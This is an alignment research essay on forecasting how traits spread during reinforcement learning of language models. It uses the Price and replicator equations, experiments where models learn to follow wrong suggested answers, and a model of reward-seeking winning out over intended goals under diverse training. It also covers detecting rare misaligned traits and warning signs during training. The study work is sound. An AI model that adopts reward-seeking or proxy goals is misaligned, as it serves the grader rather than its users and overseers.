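Language models usually start reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn from example answers. Researchers can measure a model's behavior between the two stages and try to predict which traits will spread during reinforcement learning.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this spread with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait can spread without being the reason for success. When Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, floppy ears and spotted coats also became more common. Similarly, reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward ignores if the trait tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

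Suppose a share p of a model's answers has some trait. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω. The average of ω is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. For any trait that depends only on the answer itself, the Price equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and the trait

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes simpler. Let ω₁ be the average factor for answers with the trait and ω₀ the average for the others. After the step, the share with the trait is p × ω₁. The overall average gives p × ω₁ + (1 − p) × ω₀ = 1, and combining the two gives

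change in p = p × (1 − p) × (ω₁ − ω₀)

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0 for a trait that never appears, so that trait cannot spread. The factor is 0.0099 for a trait at 1% and 0.21 for a trait at 30%, so the common trait spreads 21 times as fast if the gap between ω₁ and ω₀ is the same for both. With a gap of 0.1, one step takes the rare trait from 1% to 1.1% and the common one from 30% to 32.1%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions, changing the suggestion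 in the test had almost no effect on the model's answer.

This experiment resembles a phase diagram with one axis, in which following the suggestion is the proxy. When suggestions were right half the time, the models still learned to follow them, even though this was penalized on the other half of the questions. In the mazes, by contrast, ordinary training needed at most about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid learning the proxy. The results may differ because the arithmetic is hard for a model this small. Each question has four options, so a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a random guess.

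The Price equation matched the measured change in this behavior to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. But the equation needs the model's probabilities before and after each step, so Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting method, not a forecast. To predict a whole run, they would also need a rule for how ω changes.

The researchers also tracked 15 features of a model's internal signals while it trained on word problems. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with low reward generally became weaker. Most of this change happened within about five steps, but accuracy kept improving afterward. The initial correlations therefore showed the likely direction of change but not its size.

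### A rule for the next step

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the missing rule for GRPO, a common training method. In GRPO, a model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's advantage is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

Suppose 30% of the answers have a trait, and they score one standard deviation higher than the rest. The group's average is then 0.3 above the score of the answers without the trait. Answers with the trait have an advantage of 0.7 and the others have −0.3. Weighted by how common they are, the first group contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in favor of the trait. The second contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 against the alternatives, for a total of 0.42. In general,

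change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2 × k × g × p × (1 − p)

where the log-odds is logit(p), g is how many standard deviations the trait adds to the reward, and k is a learning constant for the training recipe. Biologists call this kind of formula a replicator equation.

The factor p × (1 − p) appears again, so the log-odds of a trait at 30% also change 21 times as fast as those of a trait at 1%. The gap ω₁ − ω₀ in the Price equation is roughly the change in log-odds, and the equation multiplies it by p × (1 − p) a second time. The share of answers with the 30% trait therefore grows about 450 times as fast as the share with the 1% trait.

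The difference in total training time is smaller, because a rare trait spreads faster as it becomes more common. The next table assumes that g stays constant and that a trait starting at 30% needs 100 batches to reach 50%.

| Starting share | Batches needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 100 |
| 10% | 370 |
| 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 28,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to removing a bad trait. If g is negative, reducing the trait from 1% to 0.1% of answers takes more than eight times as long as reducing it from 50% to 1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a misbehavior uncommon fairly quickly and still leave it in one answer in a thousand.

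Reflection AI measured p and g before reinforcement learning, using a few dozen groups of answers, and fitted k on a single finished run. A related equation then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve. Across 318 runs, these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler prediction, based on the model's best score over several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The equation for behaviors also predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different rewards. Reflection AI used such forecasts to reduce unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a rigid template.

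This is the closest of these methods to a practical forecast for large models, since Beam has 501 billion weights. But the correlation of 0.79 is for gains in reward, and a grader can easily recognize both of those habits. Misaligned goals are harder to measure. If a trait appears in one answer out of a thousand, a researcher who collects 40 groups of 16 answers has a 53% chance of never seeing it, and would then put p at zero and have no estimate of g. No sample, however large, would reveal a trait that appears only in situations the prompts don't cover.

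When Reflection AI began training Beam to admit that it didn't know an answer, the model rarely did so, which left little for reinforcement learning to reward. To raise this starting share, the developers added a round of examples, about two thirds of which declined to answer.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* uses a model's weights, rather than its behavior, from a short early part of the run to extrapolate the weights' final change. This speeds up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance. The result doesn't show that extrapolation also predicts goals, because two models with different goals could have the same reasoning performance.

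### When two strategies earn the same reward

The replicator equation applies to the identification problem. If a model has only two strategies and they earn the same reward, g is zero and both keep their starting shares. If both are better than a third strategy that fails, their shares change.

Suppose a model pursues the intended goal in 10% of its answers and a proxy in 20%, and fails in the remaining 70%. Both goals always earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage over failure. But the proxy produces twice as many successful answers, so its logarithmic weight initially grows twice as fast under the rule Reflection AI uses for GRPO. By the time failures have dropped to 5%, the proxy accounts for about 83% of answers and the intended goal for 12%, a ratio of almost seven to one.

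*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics and also focuses on the model's state before reinforcement learning. If real training works this way, one axis of a map of goals should be how common each goal is at the starting checkpoint. Developers can influence how common each goal is through earlier training.

The variety of the training tasks could be another axis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one of these, because a model can try to work out what the grader will reward in any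 task.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, which also gives a phase boundary. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

A simple race shows where such a line could come from. Suppose training is divided equally among D environments. In each one, a local trick starts out in 10% of the answers, and a different trick works in each environment. Reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of the answers everywhere. Every success with reward-seeking makes it more likely in all the environments, while each trick gains only from its own, which gets 1/D of the training. As long as both are rare, reward-seeking pulls ahead if

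D × (starting share of reward-seeking) > starting share of a local trick

The boundary is at D = 100. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the boundary moves to D = 1,000. On logarithmic axes, the boundary is a straight line with a slope of −1. In this race, both strategies are assumed to earn equal rewards, and the model is assumed to transfer reward-seeking perfectly from one environment to another. Real models may not transfer it perfectly.

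The evidence from real models is mixed. Reward-seeking appeared to increase over the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3's training may have been less varied, or reward-seeking may have been rarer at the start. A useful theory should make it possible to distinguish these explanations by measuring the earlier checkpoint and the training tasks.

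### Warning signs during training

If a dangerous regime can't be predicted before training, an early warning could still let developers stop a run in time. Notsawo and colleagues looked for such a warning in the training loss of small transformers learning modular arithmetic. They removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the loss curve and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. A map of this strength across learning rates and weight decays looked similar to a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The first 400 steps are only 4% of the full run, so this method could produce a phase diagram of grokking with much less compute.

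False alarms are a problem, however. Notsawo and colleagues note that high learning rates increase the oscillations without leading directly to grokking. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, networks that never generalized also had sudden spikes in their loss. Notsawo and colleagues add that the link between oscillations and generalization could be useful whether it is positive or negative. That flexibility is reasonable in exploratory work, but a warning system needs a rule fixed in advance, because researchers who already know the results can find a pattern in almost any map.

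Even a good detector would give many false alarms if dangerous runs are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 runs produce a wrong goal, and the detector catches nine of them but also flags 10% of the harmless runs. It will raise 108 alarms, and 99 of them will be false.

Physicists and ecologists use a more general warning sign called critical slowing down. A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. As the state gets close to disappearing, the restoring force weakens and the return takes longer. Random fluctuations also become larger and last longer, so an observer may detect the weakening without disturbing the system.

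The deep linear network of Ersoy and Wiesner is simple enough that we can calculate how much warning this would give. A feature of strength 0.8 disappears from that network when the L2 penalty β reaches 0.351. The table treats the learned strength u as a single quantity that training adjusts directly, so its recovery time is inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss at the bottom of the dip.

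| L2 strength β | Learned strength u | Recovery time compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.169 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.335 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.3507 | 0.21 | 16 |

At 95% of the critical penalty, recovery takes only a little over twice as long as with no penalty. A researcher who raised β in steps of 0.05 could pass the transition before noticing anything unusual.

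The same network can also go through a transition without this warning. At a fixed β, noise can push it out of the dip where it ignores the feature. The shape of the dip doesn't change beforehand, so the network recovers from small disturbances just as quickly until one is large enough to push it out. If a model changed its goal this way, measuring its recovery time would not warn of the change. It also wouldn't help if the random seed settled the choice between two goals early in training, before there was a stable state to monitor.

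A warning sign also has to distinguish harmful changes from other changes. Rao and colleagues studied a spike in the path of the weights, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. Slowing down or oscillating could just as well come before an improvement, such as a maze agent switching from the corner to the cheese, so stopping every run that gave a signal would prevent some networks from learning the intended goal. Developers would still need test situations in which the goals conflict to tell which kind of change was happening.

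### What would a boundary add?

The Price and replicator equations describe how a trait's share changes from step to step, without dividing the training settings into phases. A phase diagram is useful when a small change in settings leads to a different kind of result, because it shows how far a training plan's settings can change before that happens.

The competition between reward-seeking and local tricks shows how smooth equations can produce such a boundary. Each step changes the shares only slightly, but the strategy with the early advantage keeps gaining on the other. A developer planning to train on 20 environments could see from the diagram that the predicted boundary is at 100, and that adding environments would move the plan closer to it. The replicator equation also estimates how long the change would take. A run past the boundary might still end before reward-seeking becomes common.

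The diagram can also show when a forecast is too uncertain to use. Suppose the estimate of 0.1% for reward-seeking came from one example in 1,000 answers. A 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the boundary could be anywhere from 18 to about 4,000 environments. The researcher then can't call the plan for 20 environments safe, even if the theory is exactly right. Finding 100 examples in 100,000 answers would narrow the range for the boundary to between 82 and 123 environments.

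A boundary is much less useful when a trait changes gradually with a setting. Zhang and colleagues found a smooth rise in misalignment, so the position of any boundary would depend on the chosen cut-off. A graph of misalignment against loss would give more information.

All the boundaries on the maps of goals come from networks that researchers had already trained and tested. A fair test of prediction would be to publish a boundary before training a larger model to check it. The experiment with suggested answers would be a good place to start because it takes little compute, with only 12,800 training answers per run, and the Qwen2.5 family includes models of several sizes.

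This experiment has at least two plausible outcomes. The boundary might stay where it was for the smallest model, between 25% and 50% correct suggestions. Or a model might learn to follow suggestions only when they are right more often than its own answers, which would put the boundary near 90% for a larger model that can solve 90% of the questions by itself. Training that larger model once with suggestions that are right 60% of the time and once with suggestions that are right 75% of the time would distinguish the two. It should follow wrong suggestions in both runs if the boundary has not moved, and in neither if the boundary is near 90%.

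Before training the larger model, the researchers should publish:

- the predicted boundary and its uncertainty
- the test questions and the share of wrong suggestions that counts as following
- the length of training and the number of seeds, with at least ten at each point

They should also fix how they adjust the learning rate for model size, for example with the scaling rules developers already use for hyperparameter transfer. Otherwise, they could blame a failed prediction on the learning rate. Some of the runs should be close to the predicted boundary, since almost any theory can get the extremes right.

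This would test whether researchers can predict the boundary for a proxy they already know about. In a harder version, a second team would add another proxy to the training data and keep it secret until the first team had published its forecast. The first team could study the data and the starting checkpoint but could not train the larger model. Its forecast would fail if the model learned the hidden proxy at settings where the team had predicted it would learn the intended goal.
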